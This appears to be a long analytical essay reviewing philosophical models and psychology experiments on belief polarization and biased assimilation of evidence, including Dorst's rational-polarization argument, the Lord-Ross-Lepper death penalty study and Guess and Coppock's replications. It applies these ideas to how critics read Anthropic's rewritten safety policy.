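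Fryer and colleagues also asked 608 people online to read six short research summaries on climate change and six on whether the death penalty deters murder. People rated summaries as more favourable to the side they already leaned towards. Ratings from people at opposite extremes of prior opinion differed by about 0.8 of a standard deviation. More than half of the participants moved further from the average opinion on at least one topic, but this is weak evidence of polarization, because answers that changed at random would do that about half the time on each topic. The spread of opinion grew significantly for climate change but not for the death penalty.

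Fryer and colleagues concede that no such experiment can completely rule out Bayesian updating, because the participants may have had a richer set of beliefs about the world that made their reactions reasonable. The martingale property applies to those beliefs too, but checking it requires knowing what participants expected to read, and the experiment recorded only their opinions before and after reading.

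### Can predictable polarization be rational?

Dorst agrees that, under standard Bayesian models, rational people cannot foresee which way their beliefs will drift. He argues that people often do foresee this, and that such drift can still be rational.

One of his examples is the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who in 1961 was choosing between Harvard and Oxford for graduate study. Cohen had no opinion on whether philosophers were right to separate truths of meaning from truths of fact. Most students at Oxford thought they were, and most at Harvard thought they weren't. Once he chose Oxford, he could therefore predict which way his opinion would move, even though the choice was no evidence on the question.

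Dorst gives a more exact argument in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*. Nathan is undecided about two claims, that abortion is wrong and that guns increase safety. He sees no connection between them, so he is 50% confident that they are either both true or both false. He is about to immerse himself in politics. He thinks there is at least a 40% chance that he will become a Republican who is 70% confident that both are true, and at least a 40% chance that he will become a Democrat who is 70% confident that both are false. His expected future confidence that the claims are either both true or both false is therefore at least 56% (0.8 × 0.7), which is higher than his current 50%.

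Nathan could avoid the breach by raising his 0.5 in advance, on the grounds that a party that is right about one issue is more likely to be right about another. Dorst replies with a proof that covers any starting beliefs. It assumes only that Nathan expects his opinions on the two issues to move together, and that he doesn't expect to end up seeing the claims themselves as more opposed than he does now. Both assumptions are plausible for somebody entering a polarized debate.

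Dorst explains how such drift could be rational by appealing to evidence that is ambiguous in a different sense from Fryer's. The person is rationally unsure how confident the evidence should make them. In his example, Haley has seven seconds to decide whether a string of letters with gaps can be completed to make a word, as P-A-ET can to make "planet". A fair coin has decided whether her string has a solution, so she starts out 50% confident that it does. If she finds a word, she knows she should be certain. If she doesn't, there may be none, or she may be missing something obvious.

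On the standard account, all Haley learns from a failed search is that she failed. Dorst thinks she can also be sensitive to whether the string looks like a word, without being able to tell for certain that it does:

| What happens | Probability | Confidence in a word, standard account | Confidence in a word, Dorst's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no word | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| There is a word and she misses it | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
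| There is a word and she finds it | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.50 | 0.58 |

Haley can therefore expect her confidence to rise on average, which violates the martingale property. But she can also expect to become more accurate. The average squared gap between her confidence and the truth is 0.25 before the search. After it, the gap is 0.17 on the standard account and 0.08 on Dorst's account. Dorst counts an update as rational if the person would be willing in advance to base their decisions on the resulting beliefs, and Haley's update passes this test. He lists the models of Rabin and Schrag and of Fryer and colleagues among those that fail it. The overconfident person in the earlier example shows why. With a confidence of 0.84, they would accept a bet that is worth taking only if the claim is at least 80% likely, although it is actually 75% likely.

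Dorst tested the effect on people. For one group, a string had a solution if a coin landed heads, and for the other if it landed tails. After searching, the first group's average confidence in heads was 57.7% and the second's was 36.3%. Other participants saw marbles drawn from urns, where one colour settled the question and the other was a weak but clear hint. Their opinions moved apart significantly less. Dorst accepts that this shows only that he could predict the drift, not that the participants could. The experiment also cannot show that they were rational, since people who lowered their confidence too little after a failed search would have produced similar averages.

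A single search changes Haley's confidence only a little. After many searches, her average confidence that each coin landed heads is about 0.58, so she becomes almost certain that more than half of them did, though she knew from the start that this had only about a 50% chance of happening. Dorst concedes that his full standard of rationality forbids this, so he uses a weaker one. It requires only that each step be expected to improve her accuracy on the questions she should care about, and it lets her forget the letters once she has formed an opinion. Each step then looks worthwhile when she reaches it, even though at the start she would have expected the whole series to mislead her. A reader could reasonably accept that the single search is rational without accepting that the whole series is.

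*Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that even the single search goes wrong. Haley can observe whether she has a hunch that the string looks like a word. If she has beliefs about how often such hunches occur when there is a word and when there isn't, she can update on the hunch like any other evidence, and her average stays at 0.50. The reply grants that nobody can keep track of beliefs about everything they might observe, and that this may be how people polarize in practice, but it treats the resulting drift as faulty reasoning.

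Dorst answers that Haley cannot always tell which evidence she has received. In his model, her evidence warrants a confidence of 2/3 only when there is a word, so if she could tell that it warranted 2/3, she would know that there was one. She may know how confident she is and still doubt whether she is as confident as she should be.

A commenter on the reply tried to turn the drift into a guaranteed loss for Haley. Using Dorst's 0.58, a buyer would pay her 50 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar on heads. They would also agree now on a price of 42 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar on tails, because she expects to value it at that after her search. The buyer would pay 92 cents in total for a certain dollar. But Haley currently values the tails ticket at 50 cents, so she has no reason to sell it for 42. If the buyer instead waits and pays her actual price after the search, the buyer loses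 about 17 cents whenever there is no word, which is half the time.

So the bet does not refute Dorst. The remaining dispute is whether a rational person can always tell what they have learned. Someone who finishes a company's long safety framework with a vague sense that it contains a loophole is more like Haley than like the reasoner in the reply.

### Searching harder for flaws in unwelcome evidence

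In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, the philosopher Thomas Kelly asks whether it is reasonable to examine unwelcome evidence more closely than welcome evidence. He distinguishes this from dogmatism, in which a person dismisses evidence merely because it conflicts with what they believe. If two equally reliable authorities disagree, a dogmatist's final opinion depends on which one they consulted first. Kelly thinks the order in which evidence arrives should not affect what it is reasonable to believe.

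He illustrates the difference with Cebes, a character in Plato who hears Socrates argue that the soul is immortal. In one version, Cebes reasons that the conclusion is false, so the argument must contain a mistake. In the other, the same suspicion makes him study the argument until he finds a real equivocation in it. He would have missed it if he had been neutral, but he now rejects the argument because of the equivocation, which is as good a reason as it would be if a believer in immortality had found it.

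Close study can also turn up other explanations. If a state with the death penalty has a lower murder rate than its neighbour, someone who believes in deterrence will probably accept deterrence as the cause, while a doubter will look for another explanation and may find a good one. The doubter should then be less confident than the believer that deterrence explains the difference, because how strongly evidence supports an explanation depends partly on which alternatives one knows about. Kelly treats how long to spend looking as a practical question, which can depend on things like whether one has a plane to catch.

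Dorst reports that Kelly thinks the resulting polarization is rational only if people don't realise they are being selective. People who know they looked for flaws only in unwelcome studies should not be surprised to have found them only there. If they looked hard at an unwelcome study and found no flaws, they should take it more seriously than before.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company's supporter gives a probability of 0.8 to the claim that it handles risks well. A flawed critical report has a probability of 0.2 whether or not the claim is true, while a sound one has a probability of 0.1 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false. When a critical report appears, the supporter's confidence should fall to 0.67 before checking it for flaws. If a thorough search then finds a flaw, confidence should return to 0.80, and if the report proves sound, it should fall to 0.50. Weighted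 by their probabilities, these two results average 0.67, so the search doesn't favor either side on average. The supporter's reasoning becomes biased if they return to 0.80 when the search finds a flaw but ignore a search that finds none and stay at 0.67. The average is then 0.74, and someone who always did this could predict that scrutinizing critical reports would restore some of their confidence.

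Dorst argues, against Kelly, that people who search selectively for flaws will on average become more confident that a flaw exists, even if they know they are being selective. As with searching for a word, someone who finds a flaw knows it is there, but someone who finds none may have missed one. Psychologists have also found that people are better at spotting fallacies in arguments for conclusions they reject. Examining the study in which they are most likely to find a flaw if there is one can therefore be the best way to improve their accuracy at that moment. In Dorst's simulations, the beliefs of agents who chose studies this way drifted apart, though the agents differed only in which side's flaws they were better at finding.

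His argument covers people who cannot tell how thorough their search was. A thorough search removes the ambiguity and standard updating applies again, so his argument does not excuse the supporter who stays at 0.67.

### Where the predictions differ

Under all these accounts, two people can draw different conclusions from a single event, but the accounts differ on what happens over a longer record of events and on what would lead people to agree.

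| Account | Could someone predict the average drift without knowing what evidence will come? | Does the order of the evidence matter? | What happens if all the evidence is clear? | What should narrow the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule with different background beliefs | No, if they share the person's own expectations | No | People can still diverge | Settling the background question |
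| Rabin and Schrag | Yes | Yes | The drift continues, because people misread clear signals too | Having someone else check what each signal was |
| Fryer and colleagues | Yes | Yes | The drift stops | Keeping a record of which evidence was ambiguous |
| Dorst | Yes | Not in the word searches | The drift stops | Comparing individual findings, and searching both sides equally hard |

Under Dorst's account and both models of bias, a person can end up almost certain of something false, so extreme confidence does not distinguish the three, but opponents' views of individual pieces of evidence might. Dorst expects two people who discuss a single fact to agree often on which side it supports and to disagree mainly about what all the evidence supports, because neither can recall and share everything behind their opinion. In the two models of bias, opponents remember the same item as evidence for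 opposite sides.

The argument over Evan Hubinger's old statement about when Anthropic would pause fits the models of bias better in this respect, because people who read the same text disagreed about what he had claimed. But different background beliefs about how firm the policy was could have produced the same disagreement, and a single exchange cannot show whether any of them would have interpreted the statement the same way if a friend had made it.

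## Experiments that show opposed groups the same evidence

When people argued over Hubinger's old statement, nobody had recorded what they thought of Anthropic beforehand. Since the 1970s, psychologists have run experiments in which they sort people by opinion in advance, give them all the same evidence and ask what they think afterwards. The best-known results suggest that shared evidence makes opponents disagree more, but those results depend heavily on how the experimenters measured change and what they compared it with.

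### A false alarm that did no harm

An accident that safeguards stop in time can be interpreted in two ways, much like a safety retreat. In three studies reported in *Biases in the Assimilation of Technological Breakdowns*, Plous (1991) gave supporters and opponents of a technology the same account of such an accident. In the study of nuclear deterrence, which Benoît and Dubra describe, he divided participants by whether they thought the strategy made the United States safer or less safe. They all read an article about a real three-minute crisis in which a false alarm put the country on heightened readiness for nuclear war with the Soviet Union. Afterward, each group was more convinced of its original view.

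Supporters commented mostly on the safeguards that had worked, and opponents on the breakdown. Plous also asked participants which of the two mattered more. Those who chose the safeguards had come to think deterrence was safer, while those who chose the breakdown had come to think it was more dangerous.

Plous accepted that the incident could reasonably count either way. But supporters and opponents of deterrence interpreted it in opposite ways, so he concluded that people wanted to keep their opinion and adopted whichever standard let them do so.

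Benoît and Dubra argue that people's standards produced their opinions, rather than the other way around, by the sorting process described earlier. Most of the participants had heard of the false alarm before the experiment. Someone who knew that the warning system had failed, and still thought deterrence was safe, had probably trusted safeguards all along. An earlier draft of their work, *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization* (2016), makes the same reply about the nuclear accident at Chernobyl. Plous found that opponents of nuclear energy were much more likely to think Chernobyl relevant to American reactors. He thought their opposition explained this judgment, but they could equally have come to oppose nuclear energy because they judged such accidents relevant.

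If participants already knew about the false alarm, they learned little from the article, and a careful reasoner does not count the same event twice. This is a weak point in Benoît and Dubra's reply, which supposes that the article added details. Plous also ran a version with near misses that participants had not heard of, and the groups' opinions moved apart there too. These participants had a good reason to change their minds, since they were learning something new, but Benoît and Dubra can't explain this result by what participants already knew about the incident. They have to assume that participants had formed their opinions from other, similar near misses, which is plausible but unproven.

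Participants with strong convictions and those who said they were highly involved in the issue polarized the most. Benoît and Dubra take this as support for their explanation, because involved people have probably seen much the same evidence and divided according to their background beliefs. But people who care most about an issue also have the strongest motive to protect their opinion of it, so Plous's explanation predicts the same result.

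### Two invented studies of the death penalty

The experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, who named biased assimilation, is better known. Guess and Coppock (2018) repeated it in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* and describe the original procedure in their online appendix. In 1979, 151 Stanford undergraduates answered three questions about the death penalty in class. The experimenters selected 48 with strong and consistent views, half in favour and half against.

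Each student read about two invented studies. One found that the death penalty deters murder, and the other found that it does not. One compared murder rates before and after states adopted the penalty, while the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. The experimenters varied which method went with which finding, so a preference for one method could not explain why the two groups disagreed about the studies' quality.

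The students first saw only a brief statement of one study's result and reported how their views had changed, on a scale from −8 to 8. Then they read about the study's method, some criticisms and the researchers' replies. They rated how well the researchers had done the study and how convincing it was, wrote an essay explaining their ratings, and reported their change of view again. They then did the same with the other study.

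Guess and Coppock reprint one of their updated texts, in which two fictitious researchers compare ten pairs of neighbouring states. In eight pairs, the state with the death penalty has the higher murder rate. Critics object that ten other pairs might have given the opposite result. The researchers try ten others and find the same pattern in seven. A reader could reasonably consider this evidence suggestive or flimsy.

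Supporters of the death penalty rated the study that found deterrence 3.1 points higher for quality than the study that found none. Opponents rated it 1.8 points lower. Lord and colleagues accepted that such ratings could be reasonable in themselves. They objected to what the students then did with them:

| What the students had just read | Supporters' reported change | Opponents' reported change |
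|---|---|---|
| Bare result: the penalty deters | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| Bare result: it does not deter | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Full account of the study finding deterrence | +0.8 | −0.9 |
| Full account of the study finding none | +0.7 | −0.8 |
| Both full accounts combined | +1.5 | −1.7 |

A plus sign means greater support for the death penalty. When the students knew only the results, both groups shifted their opinions in the direction each study supported. After they read the full accounts, every shift was in the direction of the group's original opinion. The students' reported beliefs about deterrence followed the same pattern, with overall changes of +1.4 for supporters and −1.8 for opponents.

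Opponents of the death penalty who read the full case for deterrence reported moving 0.9 points further against it. Dismissing an unwelcome study as worthless cannot explain this shift by itself, since that should leave readers' views unchanged. The opponents might have reasoned that deterrence must be a weak theory if its defenders could do no better, or the reported shift might reflect something other than a change of mind.

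### Asking people how much they changed

Lord and colleagues had relied on participants' own reports of how their opinions changed. Miller and colleagues (1993) and Kuhn and Lao (1996) collected such reports too, but also asked for opinions before and after the reading and calculated the difference. According to Benoît and Dubra, both teams found polarization in the participants' reports but not in the calculated differences. Munro and Ditto (1997) found the same discrepancy. Guess and Coppock add that no replication using the calculated measure had found polarization.

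Benoît and Dubra are unsure how to interpret this. People asked how their opinion has changed may instead report their current opinion. An opponent of the death penalty who has just written an essay criticising a study in its favour may choose "more opposed" just to show that the study did not persuade them.

The calculated measure has faults too. People selected for extreme answers tend to give milder ones the next time, because some of the extreme answers were partly due to chance. People who start at the end of the scale also can't record a stronger opinion. So the reported changes probably overstate polarization, and the calculated ones may understate it.

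These experiments also offer a rough check on Benoît and Dubra's claim that groups polarize over familiar evidence but not over unfamiliar evidence. Miller and colleagues found self-reported polarization over the death penalty but not over affirmative action, where shifts apart and shifts closer together cancelled out. They had no convincing explanation, but guessed that participants knew the arguments about affirmative action less well. Munro and Ditto gave people arguably unfamiliar evidence about stereotypes of gay people, and found no polarization in one experiment but some in the next. Results are also mixed for the prediction that people with stronger opinions polarize more. Miller and colleagues found this in reported changes on the death penalty, but Kuhn and Lao did not find it.

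### What a comparison group adds

Guess and Coppock's main objection, which applies to both measures, is that every student in the 1979 experiment read mixed evidence, so the results cannot show what similar students would have reported after reading something else.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that opponents of the death penalty report becoming about 3 points more opposed whenever they spend half an hour reading and writing about it. An experimenter who gives them all mixed evidence sees a change of −3 and concludes that the evidence made them more opposed. But suppose the experimenter had randomly assigned some opponents to read two studies favouring deterrence, and they reported −2, while others read two studies against it and reported −4. The evidence would then have moved people in the direction it pointed, and the experimenter would be wrong to blame it for the reported hardening,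 which came from something else about the session. Thinking about a subject may really strengthen opinions, or the question may invite that answer.

Random assignment also deals with the faults of the calculated measure. If extreme answers become milder by chance, they do so about equally in every group, so the change doesn't bias the comparison between groups.

Guess and Coppock use the word "backlash" for a person moving against the evidence. They imagine three opinions that the same person might express: one after reading positive information, one after reading negative information, and one after reading neither. The effects of the information are then

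$$\tau_{\text{pos}}=Y(\text{pos})-Y(\text{control}),\qquad \tau_{\text{neg}}=Y(\text{neg})-Y(\text{control})$$

A person shows backlash if $\tau_{\text{pos}}$ is below zero or $\tau_{\text{neg}}$ is above zero. Nobody can observe all three opinions in one person, so Guess and Coppock compare the averages of randomly assigned groups. An average with the expected sign does not prove that every individual moved in that direction.

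Their online death penalty experiment included an exact repeat of the 1979 procedure with 118 people. Supporters again gave the study that found deterrence a higher quality rating, by 3.24 points, and opponents gave it a lower one, by 2.81 points. Supporters reported a change of +2.58 points and opponents −3.06. The numbers are larger than in 1979, possibly because participants used sliders, but the overall pattern is the same. Unlike in 1979, even the bare results divided people, with opponents reporting a change of −0.44 after learning that a study had found deterrence. So it is risky to conclude from the 1979 table that people polarize only once they start looking for flaws.

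The other participants in the experiment read different pairs of reports, some favourable to deterrence, some unfavourable and some inconclusive. Guess and Coppock compared these randomly assigned groups and found that people on both sides had moved towards the evidence, regardless of how change was measured.

### How far unwelcome evidence moved people

Guess and Coppock ran two other experiments. In June 2016, shortly after a mass shooting in Orlando, they surveyed 2,122 people from a nationally representative sample of Americans about gun control. Some read nothing, and others saw graphs from an invented article that linked strict gun laws with either less or more gun violence.

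For the minimum wage experiment, 1,169 people recruited online each watched two videos. Some saw two videos for a higher minimum wage, some saw two against, and some saw one of each. A further group watched videos about mundane details of state wage laws. The presenters included a former US labour secretary on one side and an economics professor on the other. The death penalty experiment had 686 participants. (These counts follow *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*, a note that corrects small errors in the published article and leaves its conclusions unchanged.)

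The table shows the effect of evidence against each group's opinion. "Supporters" are people who favoured stricter gun laws, a higher minimum wage or the death penalty. If people follow the evidence, supporters' numbers should be negative and opponents' positive.

| Question | Effect on supporters | Effect on opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Gun control: index of four policy questions | +0.04 | +0.05 |
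| Gun control: share who want stricter laws | −7 percentage points | +2 percentage points |
| Minimum wage: preferred hourly amount | −$1.70 | +$0.60 |
| Minimum wage: support for raising it (1 to 7) | −0.48 | +0.77 |
| Death penalty: support, per report (1 to 7) | −0.33 | +0.07 |
| Death penalty: belief that it reduces crime, per report (1 to 7) | −0.36 | +0.31 |

The only number with the wrong sign is the +0.04 in the top row, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The effects of 2 percentage points, $0.60 and 0.07 on opponents have the right sign but, like the effect on opponents in the top row, are too uncertain to rule out chance at the usual 5% level.

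Guess and Coppock also estimated the effects of welcome evidence, for 24 estimates in all. Of these, 23 are in the direction of the evidence, and 11 are statistically significant. They calculate that a result this lopsided would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand, but their test assumes that the 24 estimates are independent, even though the same people answered two questions in each experiment. The individual effects are more persuasive. For example, about 93% of the gun control supporters who were shown no evidence still wanted stricter laws, compared with about 85% of those who saw evidence linking strict laws to more violence.

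Among both supporters and opponents of the death penalty, and of raising the minimum wage, unwelcome evidence had larger estimated effects than welcome evidence. Part of the reason is that people with strong views have little room to move further in the same direction. Under Bayes' rule, someone who is already confident should also change their view more in response to opposing evidence than to equally strong supporting evidence.

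None of these comparisons matches the original claim exactly, because Lord and colleagues were writing about mixed evidence. The death penalty experiment comes closer, although it had no group that read nothing. Opponents who read one study on each side ended up believing in deterrence more than opponents who read two inconclusive studies, by 0.30 points on the seven-point scale. If mixed evidence polarized people, these opponents should have believed in it less. Supporters who read one study on each side also believed in deterrence more than those who read two inconclusive ones, by 0.28 points, although that difference could be chance.

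This test is more informative for beliefs about deterrence than for support for the death penalty. Opponents who read mixed evidence ended at about 1.8 on the support scale, which starts at 1, so they had little room to become more opposed.

The minimum wage experiment is the best remaining evidence that mixed material can spread opinions out. After one pair of opposing videos, people's preferred wages had a standard deviation of $4.28, compared with $2.77 among those who watched the videos about wage laws. The spread of answers on whether to raise the wage also grew. Guess and Coppock point out that this could happen without anyone moving against the evidence, if some people responded to it more strongly than others.

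They also looked for backlash among people with extreme opinions, people who cared most about the issue, and members of each party, but found no convincing case. Among people who considered gun control unimportant, those who read evidence against it scored slightly higher on the policy index, but the effect disappeared after a correction for the number of comparisons. Theories of motivated reasoning also would not predict backlash among people with little interest in a subject.

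### Criticising evidence and still learning from it

The participants who gave the unwelcome death penalty study a low rating still took it into account. Guess and Coppock note that people can update on evidence even when they rate it as poor, and their own results support this. Lord and colleagues tested for biased assimilation by measuring how students rated the studies, but a low rating does not show that someone learned nothing.

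Something similar happened in a 1987 experiment by Kunda, which Benoît and Dubra reexamine. Participants read an article claiming that women who drink a lot of coffee are at risk of a certain disease. When the article called the disease serious, women who drank a lot of coffee found the claim less convincing than others did. When it called the disease harmless, they found it as convincing as everyone else did. In both versions, the heavy coffee drinkers put their own chance of developing the disease about 30% higher than light drinkers did. So although their criticism of the article looks like motivated reasoning, they seem to have believed it anyway.

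People tend to rate otherwise identical information more favourably when it suits their politics. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto and colleagues, 2018) combined 51 experiments with over 18,000 participants and found an average correlation of 0.245 between whether information suited people's politics and how favourably they rated it. If half the people saw the welcome version, that corresponds to a gap of about half a standard deviation. Someone who saw the welcome version would then give a higher rating than someone who saw the unwelcome version about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias. The correlation was similar for liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255). The paper covers how people evaluate information and does not measure how much that information changes their beliefs.

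*Seeing the same evidence differently* (2026), a survey experiment on American adults, again found that people rate experts and their findings more highly when they agree with them. The effect was strongest among people who saw the issue as a moral one. As their moral conviction rose, they gave higher ratings to findings they agreed with, which suggests that they became less critical of their own side's evidence. Their general attitude to science barely changed. Many people who write about AI companies regard keeping a safety promise as a moral matter. The experiment therefore gives some reason to expect them to be lenient towards reports that support their view of a company, but it does not show that they learn nothing from other reports.

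People sometimes believe a claim more strongly after reading a correction, though this seems to be rare. In a 2010 experiment by Nyhan and Reifler, conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction before the American invasion became more likely to believe that it did have them. Benoît and Dubra point out that the correction also mentioned old stocks of chemical weapons and a decision to destroy them, which a reader could take as a sign that Iraq had been hiding something. Nyhan and Reifler later used a plainer correction and did not find the effect, though they suggested several possible reasons for the different result. Wood and Porter, in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, then tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people, and none backfired.

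Guess and Coppock do mention exceptions. In one experiment, correcting a myth about vaccines made people who were already wary of vaccines less willing to get vaccinated, and a later experiment found the same effect. This result is about people's intentions, which can change without their beliefs about the facts changing in the same direction.

### From a study's result to a company's choice

In Guess and Coppock's experiments, it was fairly clear which side the evidence supported. A reader might call the comparison of neighbouring states badly designed, but few would take higher murder rates in death penalty states as a sign that the penalty works. The shifts in opinion are therefore roughly what sound reasoning would produce. The results count against the idea that committed people routinely treat unwelcome evidence as support for their own views. They are much less informative about cases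 where people disagree about which side the evidence supports.

A lab's decision to drop a pledge is closer to Plous's false alarm in this respect, but unlike the false alarm, it is deliberate. Anthropic chose when to rewrite its policy and wrote the explanation knowing that employees, governments and customers would read it. Observers therefore have to judge why the company acted and what it could have announced instead, as well as what the change will do. Someone reading a study of murder rates might ask similar questions about the researchers, but a policy change has no result to examine apart from the company's choice.

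The participants in these experiments read about fictional researchers, so they had no history with them. Habryka and Mowshowitz, however, had dealt with Anthropic or its staff for years. Their experience is evidence about the company, and it may justify a reaction that would look biased in someone who had read only the new policy.

The lesson about measurement applies more directly, because most of what we know about changes of mind after February comes from people's own descriptions. The commenter who said he no longer took Anthropic's publications at face value was reporting his own change of opinion, as the Stanford students did when they rated theirs from −8 to 8. He may have been right about himself, but in the death penalty experiments such self-reports showed polarization when before-and-after measurements did not.

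The February reactions also lack a comparison group. We do not know what the same critics would have written that month if Anthropic had published a new version that kept the pledge, and some might have been nearly as harsh. Unlike survey participants, commentators write for readers who remember their earlier positions, which puts pressure on them to stay consistent. A critic who privately came to trust the company a little more after reading its Risk Reports might still publish a list of the reports' flaws.

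## Experiments built to separate bias from differences in belief

A critic who finds fault with everything Anthropic publishes may want the company to look bad, or may have good reason to expect faults. Researchers call this an identification problem. People who want a claim to be true usually believe it already, so researchers cannot tell from their reactions alone whether the desire or the prior belief is responsible.

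Assigning people to conditions at random does not always separate bias from differences in belief. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) criticised two standard designs in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*. In Outcome Switching, everyone reads about the same research method, but the experimenter tells some people that it reached a conclusion that suits their politics and others that it reached the opposite one. In Party Cues, everyone reads the same information, but the experimenter varies which side endorses it. Either design isolates motive only if the switch changes nothing else that affects how people reason, and the switch often changes other things too.

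In a companion article, *Bayesian or biased?*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) discuss a 2013 experiment by Kahan, who told some Americans that people who accept climate change do better on a test of open-minded thinking, and told others that climate sceptics do better. People on the left thought the test more valid when told that those who accept climate change did better, and people on the right thought it more valid when told that sceptics did. They may have wanted their own side to look good. But someone who already believed that sceptics are closed-minded also had a reason to doubt a test on which sceptics did better. Psychologists have found that prior beliefs affect reasoning in this way even on non-political subjects. Both explanations are also possible for the experiments that Ditto and colleagues combined.

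Hill (2017) makes a more general point in *Learning Together Slowly*: researchers can make any pattern of learning fit Bayes' rule unless they measure or assume how probable people think the evidence is under each hypothesis. Experimenters therefore have to control people's beliefs, measure them, or find a situation in which those beliefs make no difference.

### Giving people their prior beliefs

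Jern and colleagues recruited 417 people online to test their network theory, which explains when careful reasoners should diverge. Each participant had to diagnose a patient who had one of four invented diseases. L1 and L2 were "allozedic", and Y1 and Y2 were "hypozedic". A chart showed how many of 1,000 earlier patients with the same symptoms had each disease. Participants said which class of disease they thought the patient had and how sure they were, saw two contradictory test results, and answered again.

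Suppose the chart gives Y1 a probability of 40%, Y2 25%, L2 30% and L1 5%, so a hypozedic disease (Y1 or Y2) is 65% likely. (The charts in the experiment were more lopsided.) A test identifies the right disease 70% of the time and each wrong one 10% of the time. If one test indicates L1 and the other Y1, the remaining two diseases become unlikely. Y1 was eight times as common as L1, so the probability of a hypozedic disease rises to 82%. Someone whose chart had the two classes swapped would become equally sure of an allozedic disease from the same two results. If the tests instead indicate L2 and Y2, which are about equally common, the probability of a hypozedic disease falls to 50%.

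In a control condition, one test indicated only "allozedic" and the other only "hypozedic", which should have left participants' certainty unchanged. Some participants in each condition also had to say which of the two results was more likely to be accurate. Among these, 43% became more certain when they should have under the theory, compared with 22% in the control condition. When they should have become less certain, 63% did, compared with 39% in the control condition.

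Nobody had a reason to hope for a hypozedic disease, so people's beliefs can diverge without a motive. But the 43% and 22% came from groups of only about fifty people each, and more than half of those who should have become more certain did not. Among participants who were not asked to choose between the results, the most common response to evidence that should have made them more certain was to become less certain.

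The task also bears on the dispute over biased assimilation. Correct reasoning led a participant to dismiss one test result because it conflicted with what they already believed, and then to become surer of that belief. Lord and colleagues would have called this a mistake, but Bayes' rule requires it here. The participant does not count the chart twice, because the tests make L2 and Y2 unlikely and the chart shows which of the other two diseases is more common.

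In 2025, Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues, in *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization*, repeated the task with 314 people. When people should have become more certain, 44.8% did, compared with 30.5% in the control condition, but the average change in certainty was almost the same in both. When people should have become less certain, their certainty fell by 32 points more than the control group's, on a scale from −100 to 100. They lost confidence much more readily than they gained it, perhaps partly because they had started out too confident. They gave the more likely class a probability of 72% when the chart implied 65%. Their answers best fitted a model of someone who can consider only two possible diseases at a time. Such a person would polarize less than a perfect reasoner.

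Gelpí and colleagues then added a motive. They told 1,206 people about a problem in their home state, such as acid lakes, and told half of them that one of the possible causes would raise their taxes by 5%. This made no significant difference to how people updated their beliefs. People did notice the tax, since they rated the problem as more relevant to them, but it was imaginary, and a real one might have had more effect. The experiment used a chart to supply people's priors, but liberals and moderates started out more confident that human activity had caused the acidity whatever the chart showed, which suggests that people also relied on priors of their own.

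### A message that should not change anyone's trust

Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, let people keep their own beliefs and arranged for those beliefs not to matter. His design has three steps:

1. Participants answer a question with a number, such as the US murder rate at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. They give the figure they think is equally likely to be too high or too low, which is the median of their beliefs.
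2. A computer picks one of two sources at random. True News is always right and Fake News is always wrong. Participants see a message that the answer is greater than their guess, or less than it, but not which source it came from.
3. They estimate the probability that the message came from True News, and are more likely to win a bonus if they are accurate.

The table shows which message each source sends:

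| | The answer is above the guess | The answer is below the guess |
|---|---|---|
| True News | "Greater" | "Less" |
| Fake News | "Less" | "Greater" |

A Republican who would like to believe that crime rose under Obama might guess 55 murders per million people. He thinks the answer has a 50% chance of being above 55, so he should expect True News to send "greater" with 50% probability. Fake News sends "greater" when the answer is *below* 55, which he considers equally likely. The likelihood ratio is 1, so he should trust "greater" as much as "less". The same reasoning applies to a Democrat who guesses 45 and gets a message about 45, because each person's guess already reflects their beliefs about crime.

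Thaler's model of motivated reasoning adds one term to Bayes' rule. For a message $x$ and an initial probability $p$ that the source is True News,

$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{True}\mid x)=\text{logit}\,p+\log\frac{P(x\mid \text{True})}{P(x\mid \text{Fake})}+\varphi\,[m(\text{True},x)-m(\text{Fake},x)]$$

where logit means the logarithm of the odds. The expression in square brackets is how much more the person would like the message to be true than false, and $\varphi$ is how far such wishes influence them. The middle term is the logarithm of 1, which is zero. Someone who underreacts to all evidence multiplies that zero by a fraction, and it stays zero. Someone who clings to prior beliefs changes the first term, but by the same amount for either message. So if people trust welcome messages more than unwelcome ones, neither habit can be the reason.

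Thaler ran the experiment in June 2018. Among the 897 participants who preferred one party and passed the attention checks, trust was about 62% for messages that suited their party and 53% for messages that went against it, a gap of 9 percentage points. He found a gap on eight of nine political topics. Trust in messages about neutral topics, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell in between. The gap was about 4 points for people who rated the two parties almost equally, and about 14 for those who gave one party the top score and the other the bottom. Participants also put more trust in messages that said they had outperformed others in the experiment, so the motive does not have to be political.

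This gap implies that people's beliefs about the question itself drift predictably. Someone with 62% trust in a welcome message is 62% confident that the answer lies on the welcome side of their guess, while someone with 53% trust in an unwelcome message is still 47% confident that it does. They started at 50% and considered the two messages equally likely, so their confidence rises to 54.5% on average. This violates the martingale property, which requires the average belief after a message to equal the belief before it.

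Trust in false messages was also 6 points higher than trust in true ones. If a person's wishes have already pushed their guess too high, a true message will say the answer is lower, and a false one will say it is higher, which is what they want to hear. On neutral topics, people did not trust false messages more than true ones.

The design depends on the first guess being a person's real median. Someone who guessed hastily might think harder on the next screen and arrive at a view closer to their party's, which would give them a good reason to trust the welcome message more. Thaler replies that people spent about the same time on welcome and unwelcome messages, 14.6 and 14.8 seconds. This does not fully answer the objection, because they could have reconsidered in the same direction whichever message they saw. People may also have been cheering for their party without really trusting the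 message. But half of the participants gave a second guess, and they followed welcome messages more often than unwelcome ones. Someone who only wanted to support their party could have done so in the first guess. Thaler repeated the experiment a year later with new participants and got the same main results.

### Comparing people's updates with Bayes' rule

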